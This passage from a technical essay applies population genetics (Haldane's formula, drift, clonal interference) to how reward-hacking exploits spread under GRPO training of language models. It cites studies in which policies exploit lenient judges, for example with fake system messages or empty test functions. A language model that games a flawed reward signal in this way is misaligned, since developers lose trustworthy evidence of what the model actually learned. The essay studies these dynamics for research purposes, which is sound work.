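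*Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation* argues that fruit flies may be in this situation. If so, almost every possible change to a single DNA site exists somewhere in the population at any time, and the distinction between new mutations and standing variation loses most of its meaning. But researchers dispute how often soft sweeps happen in nature. Harris, Sackman and Jensen (2018), in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II*, re-examined three studies that had reported them in humans, fruit flies and HIV. They found that all three were prone to very high false-positive rates and could mistake hard sweeps, or no selection at all, for soft sweeps. Their criticism applies to how researchers detect soft sweeps in genetic data, not to the equations above.

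### Competition between beneficial variants

Different beneficial variants can also spread at the same time. Without sexual reproduction, two mutations that arise in separate lines cannot combine, so at most one line can take over. Desai and Fisher distinguish two ways a spreading variant can lose. In clonal interference, which Gerrish and Lenski analyzed in 1998, a stronger mutation arises in a non-carrier and its line overtakes the first one. Alternatively, a rival line gains a second beneficial mutation and wins through the combined effect, even if neither mutation is especially strong.

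An established variant is safe from drift, but it can come close to fixation and still lose to a fitter rival. Suppose the variant with s = 0.01 has reached 10% when a rival with s = 0.02 founds a surviving line among the non-carriers. The rival's head start is 1/(2 × 0.02), or 25 copies. Without further drift, the weaker variant keeps rising for about 520 generations and peaks at 91%. About 300 generations later, the two variants are equally common, and the weaker one then declines to zero.

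Weak variants are the most likely to be outcompeted, because they spread slowly, which leaves more time for a rival to appear, and because more of the possible rivals are stronger than they are. Competition therefore shifts the mutations that reach fixation toward those with large effects, as *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* (2008) points out.

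Competition also wastes much of the mutation supply. When sweeps are separate, the population's fitness increases in proportion to Nμ, so ten times as many mutations produce ten times as much progress. When sweeps overlap, Desai and Fisher estimate the rate of increase in fitness per generation as

v ≈ 2s² · ln(Ns) / (ln(s/μ))²

for mutations that all have the same advantage. With N = 1,000,000 and s = 0.01, raising μ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ increases this rate by a factor of only about 1.8. Most of the additional mutations occur in individuals whose lines are already falling behind.

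Overlapping sweeps also distort estimates of the selection coefficient. Researchers often estimate s by fitting a logistic curve to a variant's rise, which assumes that nothing else is spreading. A variant that competes with others rises more slowly, so the fitted value is too low. This problem led Garcia and colleagues to study HIV, where mutations that escape the immune system later in an infection seem to spread more slowly than earlier ones. For the values used in their simulations, s = 0.5 and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁴, theory predicts interference in any population above about 1,500. Competition between equally beneficial mutations alone produced the observed slowdown. But a model with standing variation and no competition also reproduced it, so the slowdown alone could not show which process caused it in the patients.

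## What stands for population size, selection and mutation in policy-gradient training

The formulas for survival, waiting time and spread take the population size N, the selection coefficient s and the mutation rate μ as inputs. A training run has different parameters, chiefly the rollouts per step, the learning rate, the share of exploits that the reward signal accepts and the exploit's starting probability. A formula applies to training only where one of these parameters plays the same mathematical role as N, s or μ.

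Searches of the preprint literature found no paper that translates all three quantities into policy-gradient terms, but several translate some of them. Rad and colleagues, who compare GRPO with natural selection, also compare the noise from finite sampling to genetic drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) applies population genetics to successive generations of models that learn from earlier models' output, so its population consists of models rather than the rollouts in one run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a 501-billion-parameter language model, comes closest. The company's researchers predict how common a behavior will become under GRPO from its share of rollouts before reinforcement learning and its selective advantage, defined as the number of within-group standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the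 alternatives. Their equations describe growth but do not include population size or establishment probability.

Algebra can fill the gaps for an idealized policy that chooses among separate behaviors, such as an honest attempt or a particular exploit. Each behavior i has an adjustable score z_i, called its logit, and the softmax rule gives it a probability of exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k). All prompts share the same logits, and training changes them in small steps. The model omits clipping because Rad and colleagues show that it hardly affects average growth when steps are small. Equations below without a citation are derived here from these assumptions.

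### Three jobs for one number

In the biological formulas, N determines the number of new mutants per generation (Nμ), the strength of drift (a variance of x(1 − x)/N) and the starting frequency of a single mutant (1/N). N appears in all three because the gene copies alive in a generation are both the population's only record of its variants and the sample from which the next generation comes. In training, the weights store that record, and the rollouts are only a sample from it.

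The number of rollouts per step, B, is the obvious candidate for the population size N. It works for the supply of exploits, because a policy that starts with exploit probability p0 produces Bp0 exploit rollouts per step, just as N gene copies produce Nμ mutants.

The batch size B doesn't determine how rare the exploit is at the start. In a population of 256, a new mutant has a frequency of 0.4% and must gain 5.5 units of log-odds to reach one half. An exploit with p0 = 0.00001 is 390 times rarer and must gain 11.5 units. Doubling the batch doesn't change p0, whereas doubling the population would halve a new mutant's starting frequency. So p0 has to replace 1/N in any formula for the length of a sweep.

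The strength of drift depends on how far a single rollout moves the policy, which in turn depends on the gain per hit.

### The gain per hit

A hit is one rewarded exploit rollout, and the gain per hit, δ, is the rise in the exploit's log-odds that it causes. In a softmax policy, a policy-gradient step changes the logit of behavior i by

Δz_i = (η/B) · Σ A_j · (1_ij − p_i)

where the sum runs over all rollouts j in the batch, and 1_ij is 1 if rollout j shows behavior i and 0 if it does not. Advantages in GRPO add up to zero within each group, so the terms with p_i cancel. What remains is

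Δz_i = (η/B) · (total advantage of the rollouts that show behavior i)

A single exploit rollout with advantage A therefore raises the exploit's logit by ηA/B. The log-odds compare the exploit with everything else, so the other logits matter too. Suppose the exploit is the only success in its group. If the seven failures show many different behaviors, each of which is individually unlikely, their losses hardly affect the comparison, and

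δ ≈ ηA/B

If the failures all show one behavior that makes up nearly all of the policy's output, that behavior's logit falls by as much as the exploit's rises, which doubles δ. Rad and colleagues' equation includes a corresponding "geometry factor" with a maximum of 2, and Reflection AI uses a factor of 2 throughout.

The learning rate η in these formulas applies to logits, whereas a trainer sets a learning rate for the weights. How far a logit then moves also depends on the network, the optimizer and the length of the response. Lyu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Using that value for η would give a gain of about 10⁻⁸ per hit, yet exploits in their runs began spreading rapidly after a few hundred rewarded rollouts. The effective rate therefore has to be estimated from training runs. Reflection AI fits it as a single constant on one completed run and reuses it for others.

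For example, with an effective rate of 1, B = 256 and a lone success whose advantage is 2.47, δ is 2.47/256, or just under 0.01. That success would raise an exploit's probability from 0.1% to about 0.101%.

### Selection per step

A variant's log-odds rise by about s per generation in biology, so the natural counterpart of s is the rise in the exploit's log-odds per training step. If every exploit rollout earns a reward, a step contains Bp hits on average, and

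s = δBp = ηAp

In the example, s is 0.025 when the exploit makes up 1% of rollouts, 0.0025 at 0.1% and 0.000025 at 0.001%.

The largest difference between the two processes is that a gene's advantage can stay the same while the gene spreads, whereas an exploit's advantage per step grows in proportion to how common the exploit already is. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) explains that in the replicator equation, the logarithm of a type's frequency rises at a rate equal to its excess fitness, with no further dependence on the frequency. The GRPO equations from Rad and colleagues and from Reflection AI both contain an extra factor of p(1 − p), which is close to p for a rare behavior, because a policy gradient can reinforce a behavior only as often as the policy samples it.

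The difference is clearest when two behaviors earn the same reward. Two gene variants with equal fitness keep the same ratio to each other, apart from drift. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a softmax policy over fixed behaviors, the highest-reward behavior that starts out most common keeps pulling further ahead of the others with the same reward. Rad and colleagues found the same for GRPO, where the most common correct behavior eventually displaces equally correct rivals. If two equally rewarded exploits start at 1% and 0.1%, the first gains ten times as much log-odds per step.

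The biological s carries over exactly for one kind of update, which standard GRPO does not use. Rad and colleagues consider a trainer that picks the new policy directly, by weighing expected advantage against a penalty for distance from the current policy. With small steps, this produces the ordinary replicator equation, in which a constant advantage makes log-odds grow at a constant rate.

Counting time in hits instead of steps also restores a constant advantage, as long as A stays the same. Each hit adds δ to the log-odds whether the exploit is rare or common, and hits become more frequent as it spreads. A hit is therefore a better counterpart to a generation than a training step is.

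The batch size B cancels out of s because the update averages over the batch. Doubling the number of rollouts doubles the number of hits but halves each hit's contribution to the update. A larger batch at the same effective learning rate therefore makes an exploit's growth steadier but not faster, whereas doubling a biological population halves the wait for a surviving mutant.

A theorem in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, which correspond to an infinitely large batch. Under these assumptions, even very improbable outputs contribute to every update, but a wrong reward for sufficiently improbable ones hardly changes the policy within a given training time. The probability below which this is guaranteed shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Batch size can still matter in practice,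 because people often raise the learning rate along with it and because optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient.

Reflection AI provides the broadest test of predictions from starting measurements. The company fitted the constant in a related equation, for the reward itself, on one run. The equation then predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions from the best reward among several samples. The company also reports that its equation for behaviors correctly predicted whether a misbehavior, such as unnecessary formatting, would grow or shrink under different reward functions. But the researchers measured starting shares in a few dozen groups of rollouts, probably too few to detect an exploit at 0.1%, so their results support the growth equation for behaviors that are already fairly common.

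### When an exploit gains on average

So far, every exploit rollout has earned a reward. If the reward signal accepts only a share f, the remaining exploit rollouts get a negative advantage and lower the exploit's log-odds. Let q0 be the share of all rollouts that earn a reward at the start. In a large group, a rewarded rollout has an advantage of √((1 − q0)/q0) and an unrewarded one has −√(q0/(1 − q0)). Weighting these by f and 1 − f gives the exploit's average advantage:

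(f − q0) / √(q0(1 − q0))

Lyu and colleagues multiply this by p0 to get what they call the expected-advantage score:

p0 · (f − q0) / √(q0(1 − q0))

This score multiplied by η is the expected value of s at the start of training. For rewards of 0 and 1, the average advantage also matches Reflection AI's measure of selective advantage when the exploit is rare.

The exploit competes with the policy's usual output, so it gains on average only if the reward signal accepts it more often than that output (f > q0).

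| Share of exploit rollouts accepted (f) | Average advantage when q0 = 0.20 | Average advantage when q0 = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.25 | −1.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.71 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.75 | 0.54 |

The two values of q0 lie within the ranges Lyu and colleagues measured on hard and easy problems using easily fooled judges. An exploit that such a judge accepts 60% of the time spreads quickly on the hard problems and declines slowly on the easy ones.

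The threshold f = q0 does not depend on group size. If the signal accepts the exploit exactly as often as it accepts other rollouts, the exploit's advantage has the same distribution as theirs, and since advantages in a group add up to zero, its average advantage is zero. The size of the advantage does depend on group size. With q0 = 0.01 and f = 0.6, the formula gives 5.9, but no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.47.

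Several of Lyu and colleagues' results fit the sign condition. On easy problems, some exploits supplied up to 9.4 rewarded rollouts per step and still did not spread. In another run, the researchers blocked the exploit that had won before. Based on supply alone, fake system messages should have won next. But the judge accepted them 30% of the time, against 26% for the starting policy's overall output, so their average advantage was only about 0.09. They stayed rare, and a different exploit won. Across the core runs, when an exploit that spread was paired at random with one that did not, the one that spread had the higher expected-advantage score 99.3% of the time. The figure for supply alone was 97.4%, and most of the difference came from the easy problems.

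Rad and colleagues derived a similar condition for wrong answers as a group, which displace correct answers if the checker accepts a larger share of the wrong ones. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with random errors in the rewards. When the checker accepted 60% of wrong programs and 50% of correct ones, accuracy fell from about 13% to 0.16%. When it accepted half of each, accuracy hardly changed.

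A single exploit can spread even when the checker is much better than that. Lyu and colleagues measured six judges on the policy's own answers and found balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on correct answers and the accuracy on wrong ones) of 93 to 99%. But on hard problems most of the policy's answers were wrong, so even an accurate judge accepted few of them. One kind of wrong answer therefore needed only a moderate acceptance rate to exceed the average.

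The threshold also moves during training. As the policy solves more problems honestly, the rewarded share rises, and an exploit with f = 0.6 that had an advantage at the start may lose it. In the simplified setting of Shang and colleagues, the expected reward never falls, so an output that scores below the initial average generally never gains probability. A spreading exploit also raises the threshold, because its own rewards count toward the average. Once it fills nearly every group, the rewarded share is close to f, and only an exploit that the judge accepts more often can still gain probability.

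### The strength of drift

Geneticists measure drift by the effective population size, N_e, the size of an idealized population in which the frequencies of variants would fluctuate as much as in the real one. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies the same measure to word frequencies in a body of text. In haploid form, N_e is x(1 − x) divided by the variance of the change in x over one generation, where x is the frequency of a variant.

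The same definition works for a rare exploit whose rollouts all earn a reward. The number of hits per step has a mean of Bp and a variance of about Bp. Each hit changes the log-odds by δ and therefore changes p by about δp, so the variance of the change in p is δ²Bp³. Dividing p by this variance gives

N_e ≈ 1/(δ²Bp²) = B/(ηAp)²

With B = 256 and an effective learning rate of 1, N_e is about 42 million at p = 0.001 and 420,000 at p = 0.01. Using B itself as the population size would greatly exaggerate drift, because a chance surplus of one exploit rollout in training raises p by only 1% of its current value, whereas the Wright-Fisher model carries chance differences in the sample over in full to the next generation.

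Rad and colleagues model one prompt at a time, so their noise depends on the group size G instead of B, and its standard deviation is proportional to the learning rate divided by √G. They give the noise the Wright-Fisher form, in which the variance for a rare behavior is proportional to p. That form suits an update that acts directly on probabilities, but their growth equation assumes an update that acts on logits. For a rare behavior, a change in the logit is multiplied by p to give the change in probability, which makes the variance proportional to p³. The ratio between the two variances is modest for common behaviors and very large for rare ones.

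The 42 million figure is an upper limit because it includes only the noise from exploit rollouts. In a neural network, all behaviors share the same weights, so updates from other rollouts also move the exploit's log-odds.

### Mutation supply and exposure

The supply Bp0 counts every exploit rollout, but only rewarded ones can raise the exploit's probability. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply it by the acceptance rate and call the result exposure:

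exposure = B · p0 · f

A low acceptance rate can make rewarded exploits rare even when the policy produces many exploits. Lyu and colleagues considered training against the judge Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted the answer "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems. A policy that gave this answer 4.4% of the time would produce about 11 exploit rollouts per step, but fewer than one in five steps would contain a rewarded one. They decided not to run the experiment. Their untrained policy produced so few exploits of any kind that its exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted them all.

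Exposure is like the supply of *beneficial* mutants, where f is the share of new mutants that carry the benefit. The parallel is incomplete because a rejected exploit rollout makes the exploit less likely, whereas a mutant without the benefit does not harm other copies of the gene. Exposure therefore measures how often the policy is rewarded for an exploit, but not whether the exploit becomes more likely overall, which depends on whether f exceeds q0.

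A low supply of exploiting outputs may explain why some flaws in a reward signal go unused. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two such cases. The signal favored a polite tone in instruction-following tasks in one case and a rigid format in answers to medical questions in the other. The policy exploited neither flaw within the usual training time. The researchers suspect that it produced the favored style too rarely to discover the reward, but they did not train longer to check.

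An exploit's starting probability is not enough to predict when it will spread. Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial hacking rate does not necessarily lead to an earlier onset, and that the same starting policy can have very different onsets under different training recipes. We would expect this from the expression for s, which also contains the effective learning rate, f and q0.

As a mutation rate, p0 differs from μ in biology, which normally stays the same while the variant spreads. In training, the chance that a rollout shows the exploit is also the exploit's current frequency, so each hit raises both. Every exploit rollout is a fresh draw from the policy, so there is no distinction between a new mutant and the offspring of an old one.

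Shared weights provide something closer to biological mutation. Shang and colleagues describe each output y by a vector of features φ(y) and show that its logit changes at the rate

p(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ p(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where the sum covers all other outputs z, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how much their features overlap with those of y. The first term is the output's own contribution and shrinks with its probability. The second does not, so an exploit can gain without ever being sampled if training reinforces outputs that resemble it. For example, a reward that happens to favor short answers could make a lone "{" more likely.

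This input resembles mutation in that it comes from other types and does not require the variant to be present, but it can be negative. For very rare exploits, it may matter more than direct reinforcement. At p = 0.00001, the example gives an expected direct gain of 0.000025 per step, or 0.007 over 300 steps, which is far too little to notice. An exploit that rare would need either a very lucky early hit with a much larger δ or help from similar outputs to become common within such a run.

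### A probability stored in the weights

If each rollout has probability p = 0.001 of containing the exploit and each step samples 256 rollouts, 77% of steps will contain no exploit. A gene variant that no individual carried would be extinct, but the exploit can still appear in the next batch because that batch is sampled from the policy's weights, which still give the exploit some probability.

In the idealized policy, a step without exploit rollouts leaves the exploit's logit unchanged, since the total advantage of its rollouts is zero. Its log-odds may still change slightly as the other logits move. For example, if training strengthens an honest approach, the exploit's probability shrinks. Whether an exploit can be lost after its first appearance therefore depends on how far updates can lower its log-odds, not on whether it is absent from a batch.

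Like standing variation, the exploit can start growing at once, without a founding mutation. Its starting probability p0 therefore replaces both the starting frequency and the mutation rate.

In an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, a real language model behaved much like a set of stored probabilities. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on answers from two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labelled A and refused if they were labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers, not the choice of name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

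The result suggests that training mainly changed how often the model expressed each behavior and left the behaviors largely intact. But the researchers designed the two characters to be easy to tell apart. A natural exploit usually shares most of its text with honest attempts, as when a model writes an ordinary program and adds an empty test function, so updates to one will affect the other more strongly.

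### The translation

| Biological quantity | Training counterpart | Where the match fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation | One step, or one hit | Growth in log-odds is constant per hit but not per step | Derived here |
| N as the source of mutants | Rollouts per step, B | More rollouts bring more hits, but each is worth less | Supply from Lyu and colleagues; effect of B derived here |
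| N as the strength of drift | Noise in the update, with N_e ≈ B/(ηAp)² | N_e changes with p, and the formula omits noise from shared weights | Comparison from Rad and colleagues; formula derived here |
| 1/N, the frequency of the first copy | Starting probability, p0 | p0 does not depend on B and can be far below 1/B | Derived here |
| Selection coefficient, s | Gain in log-odds per step, about ηp(f − q0)/√(q0(1 − q0)) at the start | It rises with p, falls as other rollouts succeed and can change sign | Score from Lyu and colleagues; growth equations from Rad and colleagues and Reflection AI |
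| Mutation rate, μ | p0 for the first appearance; overlap with other outputs afterwards | p changes as the exploit spreads, and overlap can lower it | Overlap from Shang and colleagues; comparison derived here |
| Supply of beneficial mutants | Exposure, Bp0f | Rejected exploit rollouts push the exploit down | Exposure from Lyu and colleagues; comparison derived here |
| Extinction at zero copies | None | The weights keep the exploit's probability when a batch contains no example | Derived here |

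## Whether a first exploit rollout can be lost again

Most new beneficial mutations die out within a few generations. Whether a first exploit is as likely to be lost depends on what the trainer does in steps that contain no exploit. If those steps reduce the exploit's probability, Haldane's formula can apply exactly. GRPO doesn't reduce it on average in those steps unless something else in the policy is improving, so most of the risk of losing the exploit disappears.

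### A training rule that obeys Haldane's formula

Suppose a trainer builds each new policy by mixing the old one with the latest batch:

new policy = (1 − α) · old policy + α · reward-weighted sample

The sample consists of B rollouts. Those that use the exploit have weight 1 + s, and all others have weight 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one batch moves the policy. The results for this rule are derived here and assume that B is large and the exploit is rare.

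One exploit rollout adds about α(1 + s)/B to the exploit's probability, and each later step multiplies what remains of this addition by 1 − α. It therefore produces α(1 + s) further exploit rollouts on average in the next step, α(1 + s)(1 − α) in the step after that, and so on. The total is

α(1 + s) · [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] = 1 + s

The α cancels because a smaller α makes the addition smaller but longer-lasting. These further rollouts come from many independent draws, each with a small chance of producing one, so their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s, like the number of offspring in Haldane's calculation. The line started by one exploit rollout therefore survives with the same probability u, about 2s for small s, whatever the value of α. At α = 1 the trainer discards the old policy and copies the weighted sample, which is the Wright-Fisher model with N = B.

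The exploit spreads more slowly when α is smaller. Further rollouts arrive 1/α steps later on average, so a generation lasts 1/α steps and the exploit's log-odds rise by about αs per step.

It also affects how much use the policy gets out of the starting probability p0, which shrinks by the same factor 1 − α per step. Before it fades away, p0 produces Bp0/α exploit rollouts on average. Each founds a lasting line with probability u, so

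P(the exploit spreads) = 1 − exp(−uBp0/α)

With B = 256, p0 = 0.001 and s = 0.1, for which u is 0.176, this gives:

| α | Exploit rollouts from the starting probability | Chance that the exploit spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 26 | 99% |

A single rollout's lineage is as likely to die out at α = 0.01 as at α = 1, but at α = 0.01 the policy gets a hundred times as many chances.

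When α is below 1, the exploit's probability never reaches zero, but the exploit can still be lost if its probability shrinks so quickly that the policy never samples it again. This can happen because the expected number of future exploit rollouts, starting from a probability p, is Bp/α, which is finite.

### Cross learning and the two-armed bandit

Economists and psychologists have long studied almost the same rule, called Cross learning. An agent chooses an action, receives a payoff r between 0 and 1, and moves its policy a fraction αr of the way toward always choosing that action. This is the mixing rule with one rollout per step, except that the payoff determines the size of the move.

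*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) compared this kind of learning with a model of biological evolution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, restated their theorem in 2026. In that version, as α approaches zero, with time counted in units of 1/α steps, Cross learning follows the replicator equation over any fixed, finite period. Börgers and Sarin found the same limit for their biological model.

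The replicator equation is deterministic, so it cannot show an exploit being lost by chance. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) points out that finite populations can end up with a single strategy even where the replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture, and examines how sampling noise can have the same effect in learning. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner with two actions never changes its policy again once the probability of either action reaches zero.

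*When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) studies how often the better of two options disappears in this way. In its example, two traders manage a fund. Each day the owners check one trader, chosen with probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. If the trader's results are outstanding, which happens with probability p_A for trader A and p_B for trader B, that trader receives a fraction γ of the other's share. Otherwise the shares stay the same.

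If A is the better trader, an equation for the average change always ends with A managing everything. The real process can still end with B. If A starts with share x and γ is constant, the probability of this failure is at least

(1 − x)^(1/(p_B γ))

For x = 0.001 and p_B = 0.5, the better trader loses at least 82% of the time when γ = 0.01 and at least 14% of the time when γ = 0.001. At γ = 0.0001, the lower bound is two in a billion. Lamberton and colleagues prove that the actual probability of losing also approaches zero as γ does.

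The lifetime calculation for the mixing rule also applies here. When γ and A's share are both small, each reward to A leads on average to p_A/p_B further rewards to A, so this ratio corresponds to 1 + s. A, the better option, can be lost only because B also earns rewards. If p_B is zero, A's share can never fall and A always wins.

Shrinking the step size over time can also remove the danger. With γ = 1/(n + 1) on day n, the better trader always wins in the end. A's share may still fall, but so slowly that the expected number of future checks on A is infinite. Lamberton and colleagues link the algorithm to the Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same color, so no color ever disappears.

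### Retraining on a model's own text

Repeated fine-tuning on selected samples comes closest to the mixing rule in practice. A developer samples answers from a model, keeps those that a checker accepts, trains the model to imitate them and repeats. If the new model exactly matched the frequencies in the selected sample, α would be 1 and 1 + s would equal f/q0, the exploit's acceptance rate divided by the overall rate. An accepted exploit with f = 0.25 and q0 = 0.20 would then have a 37% chance of becoming established. With f = 0.6 the chance would be 94%, so even here a strongly favored exploit would usually survive its first appearance.

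Real fine-tuning doesn't copy frequencies exactly, but simpler language models do, and they lose rare forms to drift. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* describes a body of text in which each generation replaces a fraction α of the material with M words sampled from a model of the current text. If a word has frequency μ and appears K times in the new sample, its next frequency is

(1 − α)μ + αK/M

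This is the mixing rule without selection. The frequency doesn't change on average, but its variance per generation is α²μ(1 − μ)/M. With α = 1, a word missing from one batch is lost permanently.

The paper also tests repeated retraining on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it by counting how often such sequences occur. Each of ten generations produced 120,000 tokens, and the experiment had five independent repeats. Without a filter on the text, rare contexts disappeared, so the model predicted from fewer preceding words and its writing became more generic.

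The Wright-Fisher model gives a rough estimate of the losses in a batch of this size when α = 1 and no word has an advantage. A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of being absent from the next generation and an 84% chance of being gone by the tenth generation. A word that occurs ten times has an 18% chance of being gone by the tenth.

Filtering out words that would soon lead the trigram model into contexts it had never seen let it keep its full two-word memory for longer, but made its text more repetitive. Earlier studies that the paper cites found that adding generated text to the original data, instead of replacing that data, can prevent the decline. This fits the Pólya urn, where the original balls also stay in the urn.

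The experiment shows drift at its strongest because the paper's model assigns zero probability to anything absent from its data, whereas a large language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

### How a baseline removes most of the risk

Under the mixing rule, the trainer reinforces every rollout it samples, so any step that doesn't sample the exploit lowers the exploit's probability, even if the other rollouts are no better. GRPO's baseline prevents this because the advantages in each group add up to zero, so a step without the exploit leaves the exploit's logit unchanged.

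Each rewarded exploit rollout, or hit, multiplies the exploit's odds by e^δ. After k hits the odds are

p0/(1 − p0) · e^(kδ)

If the reward signal accepts every exploit rollout and nothing else in the policy improves, the odds of sampling the exploit can only grow. Its probability never falls below p0, so the expected number of exploit rollouts increases without limit as training continues, and the policy is certain to sample the exploit again if the run is long enough.

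The first exploit rollout also matters much less than a first mutation. If an exploit has a probability of 0.00001, one exploit rollout under the mixing rule with α = 0.01, B = 256 and s = 0.1 adds 0.000043, making the exploit about five times as likely. Half of this gain disappears within 69 steps unless the policy samples the exploit again. In the GRPO example with δ = 0.01, one exploit rollout raises the probability only to 0.0000101, but the gain lasts.

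Haldane's risk of losing the first copy by chance therefore mostly disappears, although chance still affects when hits occur. Any one hit matters little, and the gain from it doesn't fade. For an exploit with a probability of 0.1%, one hit increases the expected number of exploit rollouts by 0.0025 per step. At that rate, it would add about 0.75 rollouts over 300 steps, compared with about 77 expected from the exploit's existing probability.

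Chung, Thomas and colleagues showed in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) that whether a better action is lost can depend on the baseline. In their simplest test, one action earned 1, the other earned 0, and the baseline was −1. Because even the worse action earned more than the baseline, choosing it made it more likely to be chosen again. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the share that settled on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. They call this behavior committal because the policy becomes more committed to whichever action it happens to have tried.

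Another of their tests more closely resembles a rare exploit. Three actions earned 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best one started with a probability of about 0.6%. With the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, some of the 15 runs ended on the second-best action. With the policy's current average reward as the baseline, all the runs moved toward the best action. The second result is more relevant to GRPO, whose group mean estimates that average. The researchers also prove that the minimum-variance baseline can fail in a three-action problem where a different baseline with larger variance always succeeds. Reducing the noise in the updates therefore does not guarantee that a rare, better action survives.

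*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports this explanation. It shows theoretically that an average-reward baseline can ensure that training reaches the best policy, and it attributes much of the benefit to the policy committing less strongly to past choices.

Both papers analyze the natural policy gradient, which divides the update for a sampled action by that action's probability. A rare action's probability therefore jumps when the policy samples it, much as under the mixing rule, so the risk of early commitment is greater than in GRPO. The failure rates of 5 to 22% are weak evidence about GRPO runs, but they show that losing an action depends on whether ordinary behavior scores above the baseline.

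### An exploit that the checker rejects too often

An exploit whose acceptance rate f is below the overall rate q0 can still be lost when training uses a baseline, because its average advantage is negative. But the downward pressure weakens as the exploit becomes rare, because training can penalize the exploit only when the policy samples it.

If the average advantage is −a, the log-odds of a rare exploit fall by about ηap per step, where η is the effective learning rate. This gives

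p(t) = p0 / (1 + ηap0t)

With η = 1 and a = 0.5, an exploit at 5% halves in about 40 steps. An exploit at 0.1% would take 2,000 steps to halve, and after 300 steps it would still be at 0.087%. A harmful gene variant, by contrast, declines exponentially and then disappears from the population.

Rad and colleagues find the same kind of slow decline for wrong answers as a group. In their model, if the checker sometimes rejects correct answers but still accepts them more often than wrong ones, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share falls as 1/t². Both declines are too slow to eliminate a behavior the way selection eliminates a harmful gene.

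Penalties can therefore keep a rare exploit from spreading without doing much to remove it. If a developer later switches to harder problems, q0 may drop below f, and the exploit can start to grow from nearly its original probability.

### Honest solutions that improve first

An exploit also becomes rarer when the policy gets better at the intended task. All probabilities add up to one, so if an honest approach grows from share h0 to share h1 and the balance among everything else stays the same, the exploit's probability changes by a factor of

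(1 − h1)/(1 − h0)

If honest success rises from 20% to 80% of rollouts, an exploit's share falls from 0.1% to 0.025%. In a large group, the average advantage of an exploit that the checker always accepts falls from 2 to 0.5. The exploit's own gain in log-odds per step is proportional to both its share and its average advantage, so it becomes 16 times smaller. If the checker accepted the exploit only 60% of the time (f = 0.6), its average advantage would fall from 1 to −0.5.

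The growth of honest solutions can lower an exploit's log-odds much faster than the exploit's own reward raises them. If honest solutions behave as a single approach with share h and advantage A, their growth lowers the exploit's log-odds by about ηh²A per step. With η = 1, h = 0.2 and A = 2, that is 0.08 per step, whereas an always-accepted exploit with a 0.1% share gains only 0.002. The downward effect is 40 times larger because the policy samples honest solutions much more often.

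Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, examined a closely related problem, in which common correct solutions crowd out rare correct ones. They derived the probability that a group of G rollouts produces an update but contains no example of a rare solution. If μ is the total chance of success and τ the chance of the rare solution, it is

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

With G = 8, μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.001, about 98% of groups update the policy without any example of the rare solution. These updates raise the probability of the successes that the policy sampled, partly by lowering the probability of those it missed.

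Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size. But at intermediate group sizes, training concentrated this probability on a few of the correct actions, and most of the others became less likely than at the start. This didn't happen with very small groups, because they often produced no update, or with very large groups, because their samples missed few of the correct actions.

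Language models showed a similar pattern. On a set of competition mathematics problems, raising the group size from two to eight improved the success rate of a single attempt but reduced the chance that at least one of 256 attempts would succeed. On Qwen2.5-7B, with eight rollouts per group, giving less weight to groups with many successes raised the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts at mathematics problems from 64.1% to 70.3%.

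An exploit that the checker accepts counts as a correct answer in these calculations. Common honest solutions can therefore crowd it out too, and a method that protects rare correct solutions may also protect rare exploits.

A common answer that earns partial credit might delay a rare exploit that earns full marks. Shang and colleagues prove that policy gradient training can keep a policy near an output with a mediocre reward for an arbitrarily long time if that output starts out more likely than the best one. The delay ends if the policy moves past the mediocre answer, and honest improvement does little to hold back an exploit on problems that the model never learns to solve.

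### Noise from other updates

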